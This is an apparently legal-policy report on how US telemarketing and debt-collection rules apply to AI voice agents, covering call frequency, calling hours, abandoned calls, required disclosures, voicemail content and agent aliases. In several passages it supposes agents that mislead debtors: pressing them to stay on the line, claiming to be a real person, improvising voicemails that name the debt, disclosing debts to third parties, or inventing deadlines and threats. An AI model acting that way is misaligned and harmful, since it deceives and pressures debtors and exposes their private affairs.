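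*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on this. It studies a Chinese consumer lender that uses both human and AI callers to collect late payments. The AI sorted each answer into one of seven categories, replied from prepared scripts, and spoke in a voice that borrowers could easily recognise as synthetic. It was much less capable than the language-model agents that companies now use.

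The lender permanently assigned nearly all debts with a remaining principal of 300 yuan (about $42) or less to AI callers, and it passed larger debts to people by the sixth day after the missed payment. The researchers compared debts just below and just above the 300-yuan cutoff, using a sample of about one million cases. Separately, the lender randomly split 147,424 larger debts, all owed by people who were late for the second time. Humans called half of these borrowers throughout, while the AI called the other half for four days before humans took over.

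The AI collected less than human callers in both experiments. Among the small debts, the gap reached 9 percentage points of the overdue amount after 30 days and was still about 5 points after a year. In the randomised experiment, the AI was 12 points behind by the fifth day. Human callers then closed most of the gap, but a year later, borrowers who had started with the AI had still repaid 0.7 points less, a shortfall of about 1%. They were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to miss each of their next 12 monthly payments.

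On the first day of calling in the randomised experiment, human callers placed 6.12 calls per borrower and the AI placed 4.75. A US collection agency that called about a single debt at the human rate would use nearly all of its weekly allowance in one day. Labour costs did not limit these calls when a payment was newly late and likely to come in. The lender also used software to dial every unpaid account at fixed times of day, and its staff handled only the calls that people answered.

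Labour cost seems to matter more as the months pass. On small debts, human callers made considerably fewer calls over time, while the AI kept calling each borrower who still owed money almost twice a day through day 360. Its roughly 14 calls a week were about twice what Regulation F's presumption allows for one debt. People probably called less because few of the remaining borrowers were going to pay. The AI's calls cost the lender almost nothing, so even a small chance of payment could justify another one.

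Under US law, this lender would be a creditor when collecting its own loans, so Regulation F would not apply to its calling pattern. An American lender with its customers' consent could copy that pattern without exceeding any numerical federal limit.

It is less clear whether all those calls brought in money. The gap between the AI and the human callers narrowed after the first month, and Choi and colleagues suggest that the AI's persistence could be part of the reason. But among human callers, those who placed more calls per borrower did not reliably collect more. Only shorter intervals between calls were measurably linked to higher repayment. Borrowers assigned to callers who tended to leave the shortest intervals were called about 11 minutes more frequently than those assigned to callers who left the longest, and repaid 1.4 percentage points more that day. Those callers may have differed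 in other ways too, so the shorter intervals may not be the cause.

The lender also had reasons to limit its AI's calls. Borrowers block numbers that call too often, and the company used several numbers to get around this. US phone companies label suspicious numbers as spam, which makes people less likely to answer. If AI calls make customers less willing to pay later bills, as the randomised experiment suggests, a lender that relies on them loses future income. The researchers found no comparable lasting damage when the first call came from an inexperienced employee or fell on a weekend. A collection agency has less reason to worry about future payments, because the borrower is not its customer.

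A Dutch trial shows that software can also reduce the number of calls. *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection* (Zhou, 2024) describes how a collection agency randomly divided 7,839 borrowers into two groups in June 2020. Collection officers decided whom to call in one group and an algorithm decided in the other, while the same team of human agents made the calls for both. Zhou and co-author Qingchen Wang found that the algorithm's choices led to higher repayment with fewer calls. The algorithm made better predictions partly by using notes that collectors had typed after earlier conversations.

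Boltz (2024), a bankruptcy lawyer's commentary on the paper in *Law Review (Economics)*, points out that discussing the consequences of not paying had little effect on repayment. If that holds elsewhere, an agent that calls again only to repeat a warning will annoy people and do little to increase repayment.

The Dutch result does not mean that AI callers will call people less often. Every call in the trial used a human agent's time, so the agency gained by dropping calls that were unlikely to work. When software makes the calls, dropping them saves very little. A deployer could use the same algorithm to choose which borrowers to stop calling, or only to set the order in which the agent calls all of them. Neither study let software decide how many calls to place at its own low cost, as an autonomous outreach agent might.

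Together, the studies show that it is unsafe to rely on labour cost to limit calls. Human callers in China exceeded Regulation F's rate when they expected to be paid, and the AI was still exceeding it long after people had slowed down. A US collector that uses an agent has good reason to schedule seven calls in seven days per debt, because each additional call up to that point costs almost nothing and is presumed to comply with the rule. Call frequency then depends on the numerical limit or, where there is none, on the deployer's choice.

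### Abandoned calls and an agent that always answers

The FCC's limit on abandoned calls has also indirectly restrained telemarketers' call volume. Predictive diallers call more numbers than the staff can handle, so some people answer and hear only silence. A telemarketer may abandon no more than three per cent of the sales calls that people answer, measured over 30 days for each campaign. A call counts as abandoned if the telemarketer fails to connect the person to "a live sales representative" within two seconds of the end of their greeting.

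When no representative is free, the telemarketer must play a short recorded message giving the seller's name and number, with an automated way to opt out. It must also let an unanswered phone ring for at least 15 seconds or at least four times. The rule does not cover debt-collection calls unless they also contain a sales pitch.

The three per cent limit on abandoned calls prevents a call centre with 20 salespeople from dialling hundreds of numbers at once, because too many people would answer before a salesperson was free. An AI platform can run as many simultaneous conversations as the deployer will pay for, so nobody who answers has to wait for an agent. The limit therefore no longer restricts call volume, although the deployer must still comply with it.

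An AI agent is hardly a "live sales representative," so on a literal reading the deployer would abandon every call that someone answered. The FCC's rule has an exception that usually solves this problem. An artificial-voice sales call does not count as abandoned if the person has given prior express written consent and the message begins within two seconds of the greeting.

Two seconds can be a tight limit for a voice agent. The software has to recognise that the person has finished saying hello, and many diallers also analyse the greeting to tell a person from voicemail. If the agent then waits for a language model to write its opening sentence, it may start too late. A deployer can avoid most of the delay by using a fixed opening line and the model after that.

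The exception for abandoned calls also depends on written consent, even though spoken consent now satisfies the TCPA's requirement for artificial-voice sales calls in the Fifth Circuit. A company in Texas that relies on a customer's spoken "yes" could therefore make a call that the statute permits but that still counts as abandoned under the rule's text. Calls to ordinary business landlines raise a similar problem, because they generally need no consent under the statute and the exception does not mention them.

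A call centre that uses an agent only when no salesperson is available would still need consent to an artificial-voice call from everyone on its list, since it cannot know in advance which people the agent will speak to. The recorded message that the rule requires then can contain little more than the seller's identity and the opt-out, and an agent that starts selling goes well beyond it.

According to Hutnik and Wainwright's *Look Who's Calling* (2025), the FCC voted unanimously on October 28, 2025, to seek comment on its proposal to delete the abandoned-call rule, including both the three per cent limit and the minimum ringing time. The commissioners suggested that advances in technology, including AI, may have made the rules unnecessary, and that marketers already have an incentive to avoid leaving people in silence. Covington's *FCC Seeking Comment on Issues Related to Caller ID and TCPA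 Compliance* (2025) gives February 3, 2026, as the deadline for replies.

The FCC's reasoning is sound for a seller whose agent answers every call immediately. It is weaker for call centres that still use predictive diallers with human staff, because deleting the rule would let them dial faster, and more people would pick up and hear silence. Their incentive to avoid annoying people has never been strong enough on its own, which is why the FCC adopted the rule.

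The FCC has not yet acted on the proposal, as far as its published documents show. In its September 2026 draft order on revoking consent, the FCC left the other questions from 2025 pending, including the one about the abandoned-call rule, so deployers should assume that the rule still applies.

If the FCC deleted its limit on abandoned calls, most sellers would still be subject to the Telemarketing Sales Rule's own limit of three per cent. The FTC's version refers to "a sales representative" without the word "live", so a seller could argue that an AI agent qualifies. The FTC has not accepted that argument, and it would be a bold one given how the agency treated soundboards. A bank that makes its own sales calls is outside the FTC's jurisdiction, so it would face no federal limit on abandoned calls if the FCC deleted its rule.

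## Calling hours and inconvenient places

Three sets of federal rules also restrict business calls to between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m. in the called person's local time, but they cover different calls and make different exceptions. All three apply equally to human callers and AI agents.

| Rules | Calls covered | What lifts the limit |
|---|---|---|
| TCPA rules | Sales calls to residential subscribers, including on their mobile phones | The person's permission, an established business relationship, or a nonprofit caller |
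| Telemarketing Sales Rule | Sales calls to a person's home | The person's prior consent |
| FDCPA and Regulation F | Any attempt by a debt collector to reach a debtor, including by text or email | Consent given directly to the collector, or a court's permission |

The FCC's limits on calling hours exempt calls to recent customers, so a shop may call one at 7 a.m. under that rule. The FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule has no such exception, so the shop would still violate it. A bank outside the FTC's jurisdiction could make the same call without violating the FTC's rule.

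*Call Times*, a software vendor's guide, applies the federal window to every autodialled or artificial-voice call. Following that window is good practice, but the guide overstates the law, because the FCC's rule, as printed in the eCFR, covers only "telephone solicitation". A creditor's AI agent that calls a customer about a late payment at 6 a.m. breaks none of the three rules, but it may break state law. California requires creditors to follow most of the FDCPA's rules on conduct, including the one on times and places. Massachusetts limits creditors' calls to the debtor's normal waking hours, or to 8 a.m. to 9 p.m. if the creditor doesn't know those hours.

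Some states also set narrower hours for sales calls. Florida, Oklahoma and Maryland prohibit them after 8 p.m. Texas allows them from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. Monday through Saturday and from noon to 9 p.m. on Sundays. A scheduler therefore has to account for the state and the day of the week as well as the time zone.

### Whose local time counts

The FCC's rule refers to "local time at the called party's location". Read literally, that means wherever the person is when the phone rings, so a New Yorker on holiday in Hawaii is protected by Hawaiian time. Sellers rarely know where that is. According to Bloomberg Government's *Erosion of FCC Power Creates Hurdles to Comply With TCPA Rules*, area codes help but aren't conclusive, because people keep a mobile number for decades and through several moves.

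Software can also get calling hours wrong. PossibleNOW's *Quiet Hours* (2026), a guide from a compliance vendor, lists outdated tables that match area codes to time zones, reliance on billing addresses, and diallers that use the caller's time zone or miss a change to daylight saving time. An AI agent that takes its schedule from such a system will make the same errors.

Debt collectors have clearer instructions. In its official commentary on Regulation F, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2024) tells a collector with conflicting information about a person's location to call only when the hour is convenient in every place the person might be. If a woman has a mobile number with a New York area code and a home address in California, the collector must call after 11 a.m. Eastern time, when it is 8 a.m. in California, and before 9 p.m. Eastern time. This leaves ten hours a day instead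 of thirteen.

The CFPB's example assumes that the collector knows nothing else about where the consumer is or when she likes to talk. If she tells the agent that she lives and works in Los Angeles, her area code no longer creates much doubt, and the collector could probably call until 9 p.m. Pacific time, which is midnight in New York.

Sellers can copy this method, but the FCC has not adopted it, and a seller who follows it could still wake a customer who is travelling. The TCPA gives companies a defence in private suits over such calls if they have used due care to set up reasonable procedures. Lieberman (2026), in *A loud decision on TCPA quiet hours*, suggests that companies consider calling or texting only between 11 a.m. and 8 p.m. Eastern time. That window works across the lower 48 states on most days, but 11 a.m. Eastern is too early for a Sunday sales call in Texas, and it is 7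 a.m. in Alaska and 5 or 6 a.m. in Hawaii.

The two regimes may also measure time differently for texts that an agent sends after a call. Under Regulation F, a text counts when the collector sends it. Lieberman advises sellers to go by when the recipient gets it, so a seller should allow time for slow delivery before the 9 p.m. cutoff.

### Times and places that a debtor rules out

For debt collectors, 8 a.m. to 9 p.m. is only the default calling window. Regulation F bars them from contacting a person at an unusual time or place, or at one that the collector "knows or should know" is inconvenient. If a nurse has told a collector that she works nights and sleeps until 2 p.m., a call at 10 a.m. probably breaks the rule.

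According to the commentary, a person who uses the word "inconvenient" has always given notice, but other words can be enough. In one of the CFPB's examples, a man answers and says "I am busy" or "I cannot talk now". The collector asks when would suit him, and he says weekdays are fine except from 3 to 5 p.m. When asked about weekends, he says no. The collector must then avoid weekends and 3 to 5 p.m. on weekdays until he says otherwise.

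The CFPB doesn't say what "I am busy" would mean if the collector had not asked about the debtor's hours. The phrase probably rules out little more than that moment, so a debtor who is never asked and doesn't volunteer his hours gets no lasting protection. An AI agent can easily ask every time and store the answer as blocked hours instead of a free-text note.

A collector that learns it has called at a bad time may ask what time would be better, but it may not ask the person to agree to continue. It therefore cannot say "This will only take two minutes, is that all right?", though a language model told to keep people on the line is likely to say something very close to that. Regulation F restricts communicating, not just dialling, so a conversation that continues past 9 p.m. may also break the rule. The agent should ask before nine whether the person wants to carry on.

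If a person tells a debt collector not to contact her at home, the collector may not call her home landline or send mail to her home address. It may still use her mobile number and email address, which aren't tied to a place, unless it knows that she is at home. If she writes to the collector during hours when she has asked not to be contacted, it may reply once to each message, through the same medium. The CFPB's examples include an automated email reply. An AI agent that answered her email by phoning her during those hours would break the rule.

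A separate rule bars a collector from contacting people at work if it knows or has reason to know that the employer forbids it. Being told "I can't take personal calls at work" is enough to give it that knowledge. The man in the earlier example who told an agent "Stop calling me, I'm at work" did not mention his employer. Even if the agency wrongly decided that he had not refused further calls, it would be unwise to call him again when it knows he is working.

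A debt collector has to respect restrictions recorded in the creditor's notes, such as a note that a customer cannot be disturbed on Tuesdays and Thursdays. But the collector cannot rely on a note that she agreed to calls at 10 p.m., because consent to calls at inconvenient times must be given directly to the collector. Software that imports the creditor's file therefore has to apply the restriction but not the consent.

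### A check before dialling

A deployer could have its agent run the following check immediately before each call, not only when the call is queued, because the person may have said something relevant in the meantime.

1. Decide whether the call is a sales call, a collector's call or neither. If it could be both, apply both sets of rules.
2. List every place where the person might be, using the area code, the address and anything they have said about where they are.
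3. Work out the current time in each place, allowing for daylight saving, and stop if any of them is outside 8 a.m. to 9 p.m. or the state's narrower hours.
4. Look up the times and places the person has ruled out with this deployer, on any account, and those recorded in the creditor's notes.
5. Stop if the number is a landline at a place the person has ruled out, or at a workplace that forbids such calls.
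6. If a check has failed, go ahead only if the person gave this deployer permission that covers the call.
7. If any record is missing or unreadable, hold the call and pass the account to an employee.

Suppose the woman with the New York number and the California address has also told the collector not to call between 3 and 5 p.m. on weekdays, without giving a time zone. A cautious collector would block those hours in both places, or 3 to 5 p.m. and 6 to 8 p.m. Eastern. On those days it could still call from 11 a.m. to 3 p.m., 5 to 6 p.m. and 8 to 9 p.m. Eastern. The CFPB has not addressed this combination, but the answer follows from its approach to conflicting locations.

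The check for calling hours and inconvenient places belongs in ordinary software, not in the language model's prompt, because it involves arithmetic and database queries that should give the same result every time. The model should recognise statements about time or place during a conversation and record them correctly. The limits on how often the agent may call need a separate check.

### What an agent "should know" from old transcripts

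A human collector remembers at most a few of last month's conversations and perhaps reads the latest notes on the account. An AI agent can search every transcript the deployer has kept, which raises the question of whether the deployer "should know" everything in them.

In the CFPB's example about Tuesdays and Thursdays, the collector knows or should know about the restriction because it is in the creditor's file, whether or not any employee has read the note. If a person mentions inconvenient times during a call about one debt, the restriction applies to every other debt the collector holds, just as a request not to use a particular medium does. The case that the collector knows is even stronger when the person told the collector's own agent. This would be equally true of an agency with human staff and a paper file.

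Collectors can cite one passage in their favour, but it gives them limited support. Regulation F restricts the use of email addresses provided by an employer, and the CFPB says that a collector need not conduct a "manual review" of its accounts to find them. That restriction covers only what a collector "knows", whereas the one on times and places also covers what it "should know". Not having to review accounts manually is also little reason to excuse a collector from a search that software can run in a second.

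The idea that better memory raises a collector's standard of care is conjecture, and neither the CFPB nor any court appears to have ruled on it. The best argument for it comes from negligence law, where courts ask what a reasonable person would have done with the means available. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for losses in a storm because their boats lacked working radios that would have picked up the forecast, even though few tug owners supplied them. A collector that can search its transcripts but doesn't is in a similar position.

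One objection is that this would punish the companies with the best records and encourage the others to keep fewer. Regulation F limits that incentive by requiring collectors that record calls to keep each recording for three years, but it does not require anyone to record calls.

An AI caller's better memory is more likely to matter when a collector tries to excuse a mistake. The FDCPA protects a collector from liability for an unintentional violation if it had procedures reasonably adapted to avoid the error. A company that uses transcripts to improve its sales technique or predict repayment, but not to find out when people have asked it not to call, would have trouble defending its procedures as reasonable.

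The case for treating a collector as knowing about an inconvenience is weakest when nobody has mentioned it. For example, a scheduler may find that a man never answers before noon, or a model may detect a baby crying at 7 p.m. In the CFPB's examples, the collector learns of the inconvenience from a consumer's statement or a note in the file, never from a statistical pattern, so treating such inferences as knowledge would go well beyond those examples. Regulation F also does not suggest that a collector knows what a debtor told a different collector that uses the same platform.

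A deployer might buy live location data to work out a debtor's time zone, but it would also learn whether the debtor was at home or in hospital. For mobile phones, the ban on calls to inconvenient places depends on whether the caller has that knowledge.

### Disputes over consent and calling hours

Most of the recent lawsuits over calling hours concern marketing texts. Privacy World's *New Class Action Threat TCPA Quiet Hours and Marketing Messages* (2025) counted more than 100 class actions that one Florida law firm had filed within a few weeks. TCPAWorld's *NOT SO COZY* (2026) describes a typical complaint, filed in California in April 2026 against a loungewear company over at least two texts. Some of these suits end quickly. The National Law Review's *ALL NET NO FISH* (2026) reports that a plaintiff in a similar case against a seafood company permanently dropped it the same month.

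The main question is whether someone who has agreed to marketing has also agreed to receive it at night. InfoLawGroup's *Do You Need to Stop Sending Texts at Night/Early Morning?* calls the plaintiffs' position in two of the 2025 suits novel because it seems to require specific consent for messages outside the permitted hours. In March 2025, an e-commerce trade group asked the FCC to rule that people who have given the required consent cannot claim damages over the time a message was sent. The FCC had not acted by spring 2026, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *No Calls During TCPA Quiet Hours Unless You Consent*, and the agency's October order on opt-outs and fraud alerts did not change the calling hours.

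A federal court in Delaware accepted the companies' argument on April 30, 2026, in *King v. Bon Charge*. Phyllis King had texted a keyword to an online shop to get a discount code, and later received dozens of promotional texts, some in the middle of the night. Judge Stephanos Bibas reasoned that the hours rule covers only a "telephone solicitation", which by definition excludes messages sent with the person's permission. King had given permission by knowingly providing her number for marketing. Her claim under the Do Not Call Registry rule survived because that rule requires a signed written agreement, and her complaint did not show one.

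The decision follows the wording of the rule closely, but its weakness is that the judge considered only whether the messages related to the reason the person gave the number, not when they were sent. Someone who gives a number to get a discount code probably did not mean to invite a text at 3 a.m. Lieberman expects other courts to split on this question and advises companies to ask expressly for consent to messages at any time of day.

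*King* would have a large effect on AI callers because the FCC already requires written consent for sales calls in an artificial voice. If that consent also exempts the call from the FCC's hours rule, the rule would restrict almost no lawful AI sales calls to home or mobile phones, though it would still apply to a human salesperson who calls a stranger. State law and the FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule would then be the main limits on AI sales calls at night. The FTC's rule also lifts its hours limit for people who consent, but its wording ties that consent more closely to calls outside the permitted hours, so a general agreement to marketing may not be enough.

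A lawsuit over texts may fail in the Seventh Circuit because of *Steidinger*, according to WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Rules that Text Messages are not Telephone Calls* (2026).

In Arizona, a self-represented man sued a convenience-store chain and its mobile marketing company over about 350 marketing texts, although his number had been on the Do Not Call Registry since 2004. On April 22, 2026, a federal court let his four TCPA claims proceed, along with a common-law claim for intrusion upon seclusion (a highly offensive invasion of privacy). Orrick's *Court rejects argument that Telephone Consumer Protection Act does not cover text* (2026) reports that 146 of the messages allegedly arrived before 8 a.m. The judge found that 349 unwanted messages in about nine months could plausibly amount to a "course of hounding". In what appears to be the same case, *D'Agostino v. Circle K*, the company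 argued that no Arizona state court had applied this claim to phone calls. On June 2, the court refused to reconsider its ruling, according to TCPAWorld's *MERITLESS” AND “UNFOUNDED* (2026).

The plaintiff still has to prove his allegations. But a claim for intrusion does not depend on whether a call is a "telephone solicitation" or whether the caller is a debt collector, so it could apply to a creditor whose agent calls about its own debts at dawn. The Arizona case involved an extreme number of messages, and a customer who received a handful of early calls would have a much weaker claim.

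## Saying who is calling and why

The law also governs what the agent says once someone answers, and in what order. A sales agent must identify the business and the purpose of the call almost at once. A debt collector's agent must identify the business too, but it may reveal the debt only to the debtor and a few other people, so it has to find out who has answered before it can explain why it is calling.

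### The opening of a sales call

A telemarketer's first disclosure is on caller ID, before anyone speaks. The Telemarketing Sales Rule, as printed in the eCFR's *Abusive telemarketing acts or practices*, requires a telemarketer to send its number, and its name if its phone company supports that. It may show the seller's name and customer-service number instead.

When the person answers, the FCC's rule on artificial-voice messages requires the agent to begin by naming the business responsible for the call, using the name registered with the state. A company that advertises as Sunny Solar but is registered as SLR Holdings LLC must give its name as SLR Holdings LLC. The opt-out announcement described earlier comes next. At some point in the call, the agent must also give a contact number, which cannot be a premium-rate line or the dialler's own number.

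The Telemarketing Sales Rule also requires telemarketers to "promptly" disclose who the seller is, that the call is a sales call, and what is for sale. If the call offers a prize, the telemarketer must explain that nobody has to buy anything to win. The rule doesn't set a time limit in seconds for these disclosures. An AI agent that opens with small talk risks making them too late, and one that opens with a "short survey" before pitching solar panels has hidden the purpose of the call.

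The duty also applies when a call that began for another reason turns into a sales call. If an agent phones to arrange a repair and then offers an extended warranty, it must say at that point that it is selling something, and name the seller if that is a different company from the one arranging the repair.

### The "name of the individual caller"

Under 47 CFR 64.1200(d)(4), a telemarketer must also give "the name of the individual caller", but when an AI agent makes the call, no person is speaking on the caller's end.

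The FCC appears never to have explained how the phrase applies to such a call. The provision also covers some artificial-voice calls made to landlines without consent, including ordinary recordings, which have no individual caller either. The FCC may have meant the person responsible for the recording, or it may have extended an old sentence to new calls without considering the problem.

A deployer could have the agent name an employee who supervises the campaign, as long as the agent does not claim to be that employee. The customer would then have a real person to complain about. The agent could instead give a name of its own, but this fits the rule's wording less well because software is not an individual. The cautious course is to do both, for example: "I'm Ashley, an automated assistant. Dana Reed is responsible for this call." Few people will remember either name, but saying both takes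 three seconds and avoids a dispute over whether the agent's name is enough.

The Telemarketing Sales Rule does not require callers to give an individual's name, and neither does the FCC's rule when a debt collector's agent calls a mobile phone with the debtor's consent.

### What a debt collector must say, and to whom

In its first communication with a debtor, a collector must say that it is attempting to collect a debt and will use any information it obtains for that purpose. In every later communication, it must say that it is a debt collector. The collector must make the first statement even if the debtor makes the call, according to the CFPB's *False, deceptive, or misleading representations or means*. For example, if a debtor returns a voicemail and speaks to the collector for the first time, the agent that answers must make the full statement. A deployer can avoid tracking which statement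 each call requires by using wording that covers both cases on every call.

The collector must make these disclosures in whatever language the conversation uses. In the CFPB's example, a call is partly in English and partly in Spanish, so the collector must make the disclosures in both. Many voice agents switch languages as soon as the other person does, and an agent that made its disclosures in English before switching must repeat them in the new language. The translation must be complete and accurate, which is a good reason to store an approved version instead of letting the model translate.

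A collector must also "meaningfully" disclose the caller's identity and use its true business name. In 2018 the Third Circuit considered voicemails in which HRRG, a medical debt collector, called itself "ARS". JD Supra's *Third Circuit to Debt Collectors* reports that HRRG met the first requirement by disclosing that the caller was a debt collector. But the plaintiffs could still sue over the name, because "ARS" was not the company's full name, the name it usually traded under, or its commonly used acronym. A short, friendly name invented for an AI agent's script could cause the same problem.

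Regulation F forbids the collector to communicate about the debt with most people other than the debtor. The eCFR's *Debt Collection Practices (Regulation F)* (2020) lets the collector talk to the debtor, the creditor, a credit bureau, and the lawyers for the debtor, the creditor and the collector. For this purpose, the debtor includes the debtor's spouse, a minor debtor's parent, a legal guardian, and a deceased debtor's executor.

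A human collector usually deals with the conflict by giving only a personal name, asking for the debtor, and naming the company once the debtor has confirmed their identity. An AI agent cannot wait that long, because the FCC's rule requires it to name the business at the beginning of the call. If the registered name is "Lakeside Debt Recovery", the agent must say that name to whoever picks up and then ask for Maria Lopez, so anyone listening can infer that the call is about her debt.

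The text of the FCC's rule contains no exception for this situation. A collector could argue that the FDCPA overrides the rule because it is a statute, but a collector with a neutral registered name does not need that argument. Other collectors would do better to have an employee open the call.

People are also reluctant to identify themselves to a stranger. In *AI Agents Calling Third Parties and Associated Risks*, an article for the collection industry, Woggerman says that most people hang up if a caller asks for their date of birth before explaining the call. She suggests that the caller first offer a small piece of information, such as part of an address. She considers incoming calls the safest place to start using AI agents, because people who have chosen to call expect to be asked for identifying information.

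### A sample opening

Suppose Northgate Services, Inc., a collector whose registered name does not indicate that it collects debts, has taken over Maria Lopez's hospital bill. She has consented to artificial-voice calls on her mobile phone, and nobody from Northgate has spoken to her before. Northgate's agent could proceed as follows.

1. It opens with "This is an automated call from Northgate Services, Incorporated. May I speak to Maria Lopez?" This names the business without mentioning a debt.
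2. If the person says that she is Maria Lopez, the agent asks for a detail that a visitor would be unlikely to know: "To protect your privacy, could you tell me the year you were born?" It does not read out the year and ask her to confirm it, since anyone can say yes.
3. If the answer matches the account, the agent says, "Northgate is a debt collector. We are attempting to collect a debt, and we will use any information we obtain for that purpose."
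4. It then names the hospital and the balance, and gives a number for calling back. Within five days Northgate must send a notice setting out the debt and how to dispute it, unless the agent gives all of that information during the call.

Regulation F sets out procedures for emails and texts but does not prescribe an identity check for telephone calls. Asking for one identifying detail is a compromise, because a second question would catch more impostors but also lose more real debtors.

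The table shows what the agent could do if someone or something else answers.

| Who or what answers | What the agent could say | What it should avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Her husband | "When would be a good time to reach her?" | Asking him to pay, or suggesting that he owes the money |
| Her ten-year-old son | "Thank you. I'll try another time." | Leaving a message with him or asking where she is |
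| A housemate | "Thank you. I'll try another time." | Saying anything about the reason for the call |
| A stranger with no connection to her | "I'm sorry to have troubled you. We'll correct our records." | Calling the number again |
| Voicemail | The limited-content message described below | Her name, the word "account", or any other addition |

If the housemate asks what the call is about, the agent can say, "It's a private matter that I can only discuss with Ms. Lopez," which is true and reveals little. If he asks whether Northgate is a debt collector, the agent can repeat that sentence, but it cannot say no, because a collector may not lie to obtain information or payment. A language model that tries to be helpful may simply answer his questions. Northgate can prevent the model from disclosing the balance and the hospital's name by keeping them out of its instructions until separate software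 has confirmed the identity of the person on the line.

Federal law would allow the agent to discuss the bill with Maria's husband, but that permission is easy to misuse. Woggerman describes an AI vendor excited about running campaigns aimed at debtors' spouses, and says a group of collection professionals immediately reacted badly. A spouse who did not sign for the debt may still owe it under some states' laws on household necessities, and state rules on talking to spouses vary. An agent can seldom determine during a call whether the spouse owes the debt or which rules apply, and it cannot check that the man on the phone is Maria's husband. Her consent to artificial-voice calls also would not cover calls to his mobile phone.

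When a collector has lost track of a debtor, it may ask other people for "location information", meaning the debtor's home address, home telephone number and place of work. The caller must give an individual name, say that the call is to confirm or correct this information, and name the employer only if the other person expressly asks. The collector may normally make only one such call to each person.

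A collector should leave calls to locate a debtor to its employees, because an AI agent is badly suited to them. The agent has no individual name, and the FCC's rule requires it to identify its business before anyone asks. If it dials a neighbour's mobile phone, it probably lacks the neighbour's consent. It may also mishear the new address and use up the collector's only call.

### Voicemail and the limited-content message

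For years collectors had no safe way to leave a voicemail. Newburger's *Section 1006.2 Limited Content Message* explains that in *Foti v. NCO Financial Systems* (2006), a federal court in New York held that voicemails were "communications" under the FDCPA. A collector therefore had to say in the message that it was collecting a debt, and a relative who played the message aloud would hear about the debt. If the collector didn't say so, the debtor could sue.

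A Minnesota court disagreed in *Zortman v. J.C. Christensen & Associates* (2012), holding that a voicemail could identify the caller as a debt collector without being a communication about a debt.

Under Regulation F, a debt collector can leave a limited-content message without announcing that it is collecting a debt, because such a message does not count as a communication about the debt. The message must contain a business name that does not reveal that the caller collects debts, a request to reply, the name of at least one natural person the debtor can contact, and a telephone number. The collector may add only a greeting, the date and time, suggested times to call back, and a statement that any representative can help.

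The list does not include the debtor's name. When the CFPB wrote the final rule in 2020, it removed the name and the phrase "your account" from its earlier draft because someone who overheard either would have fewer innocent explanations for the call. An agent that improvises "Hi Maria, just following up about your account" therefore departs from the protected form by using the name and mentioning the account.

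Collectors asked the CFPB to let them refer to "agents" or "associates" instead of naming a natural person, because they could not predict who would answer the return call. The CFPB refused, reasoning that a name helps the debtor reach someone who can discuss the debt, but it allowed collectors to add that the debtor may speak to other representatives. An AI agent such as "Ashley" is not a natural person, so it has to name an employee. Northgate's agent could say, "This is a message from Northgate Services, Incorporated. Please call Dana Reed or any of our representatives at 1-800-555-0142." An AI agent may answer when Maria calls back, but it should be able to transfer her to Dana Reed if she asks.

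The CFPB's *Debt Collection Rule FAQs* confirm that a collector may use a prerecorded limited-content message, subject to the TCPA. But the TCPA rules require the message to give the registered business name, so a company whose registered name reveals that it collects debts, such as Lakeside Debt Recovery, cannot leave a limited-content message by machine. When the agent calls a landline without consent, its message must also explain how to opt out of further calls, which is not on Regulation F's list of permitted content. A state-required disclosure that the speaker is an AI is not on the list either.

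Adding words such as "press 9 to stop these calls" does not automatically make a voicemail illegal. According to the FAQs, a voicemail counts as a communication only if it conveys information about a debt, and those words convey none. But the collector can no longer rely on the protected form and would have to defend the message on its facts.

The agent must also be sure it has reached voicemail. Jackman notes in *Section 1006.2 Limited Content Message* that the CFPB's original proposal would have covered text messages and messages spoken to a person. The final rule covers only voicemail, so an agent that mistakes a housemate for voicemail and recites the message to him is not protected. The rule also doesn't protect a message that the collector knowingly leaves for someone else. If the greeting says "You've reached Tom" and the account belongs to Maria, the agent should hang up without speaking.

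### An agent called "Ashley"

Human debt collectors often use false names at work. Section 1006.18(f) of Regulation F permits this if the employee uses the name consistently and the employer can readily identify the person behind it. An employer can comply, for example, by giving each employee one alias and forbidding anyone else to use it.

Consumer advocates had objected that aliases let abusive collectors escape responsibility, and asked for a federal register of aliases. The CFPB answered that employees have good reasons to hide their names, including safety, and that an alias does no harm as long as the company can trace it. It expected that a collector that let many employees share one alias would fail this test, because the company could not tell who had been speaking.

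Section 1006.18(f) makes clear that an employee's alias is not in itself a false representation. An AI agent is not an employee, so this provision does not cover an agent that calls itself "Ashley". The name may still be lawful, depending on whether it misleads the debtor under the general ban on false or misleading statements.

An AI caller that uses a human name and a natural voice arguably misleads people about who is calling. Most people who hear "Hi, this is Ashley from Northgate" in a natural voice will assume that Ashley is a woman who works there. They may explain a divorce or an illness in the hope of sympathy, or believe that she has taken a personal risk to get them a discount. EPIC (2024) told the FCC that interactive AI calls are among those likely to confuse people about whether they are speaking to a human, so it wanted a disclosure during the call.

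A collector can reply that the CFPB accepted aliases because a name need not matter to the debtor if it does not mislead anyone about the debt or who is collecting it, and that "Ashley" misleads nobody about either. In the HRRG case, the Third Circuit rejected the deception claim because nothing in the voicemails was "materially" false, and a collector could say the same of a first name. People are also used to software with human names.

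The reply is convincing only when the debtor knows that Ashley is software. The CFPB was comparing one human name with another and had no reason to consider whether the caller was a person. That fact is material because it can affect what a debtor says and agrees to. An agent that introduces itself as "Ashley, an automated assistant" should be safe under this rule. One that tells a debtor "I'm a real person" has made a false statement. An agent that uses the name and leaves the debtor to guess falls between the two, and no court appears to have decided such a case. Separate laws that require callers to disclose AI will often settle the matter first.

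The CFPB's two conditions for aliases are still a sensible guide for naming an agent. A collector that switches between "Ashley" and "Mr. Grant" on the same account to test which name gets debtors to pay more is not using a name consistently. If an employee also goes by Ashley, the company may be unable to tell from a complaint whether a person or the software was speaking. The software is easy to trace if the company records which version of its instructions was running on each call.

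### Invented deadlines, discounts and threats

The required statements are short, and a deployer can store them word for word. During the negotiation that makes up the rest of the call, a language model composes sentences that nobody at the company has approved. The ban on false, deceptive or misleading statements covers these sentences too, because it applies to whatever the debt collector uses to collect and has no exception for sentences the company did not write.

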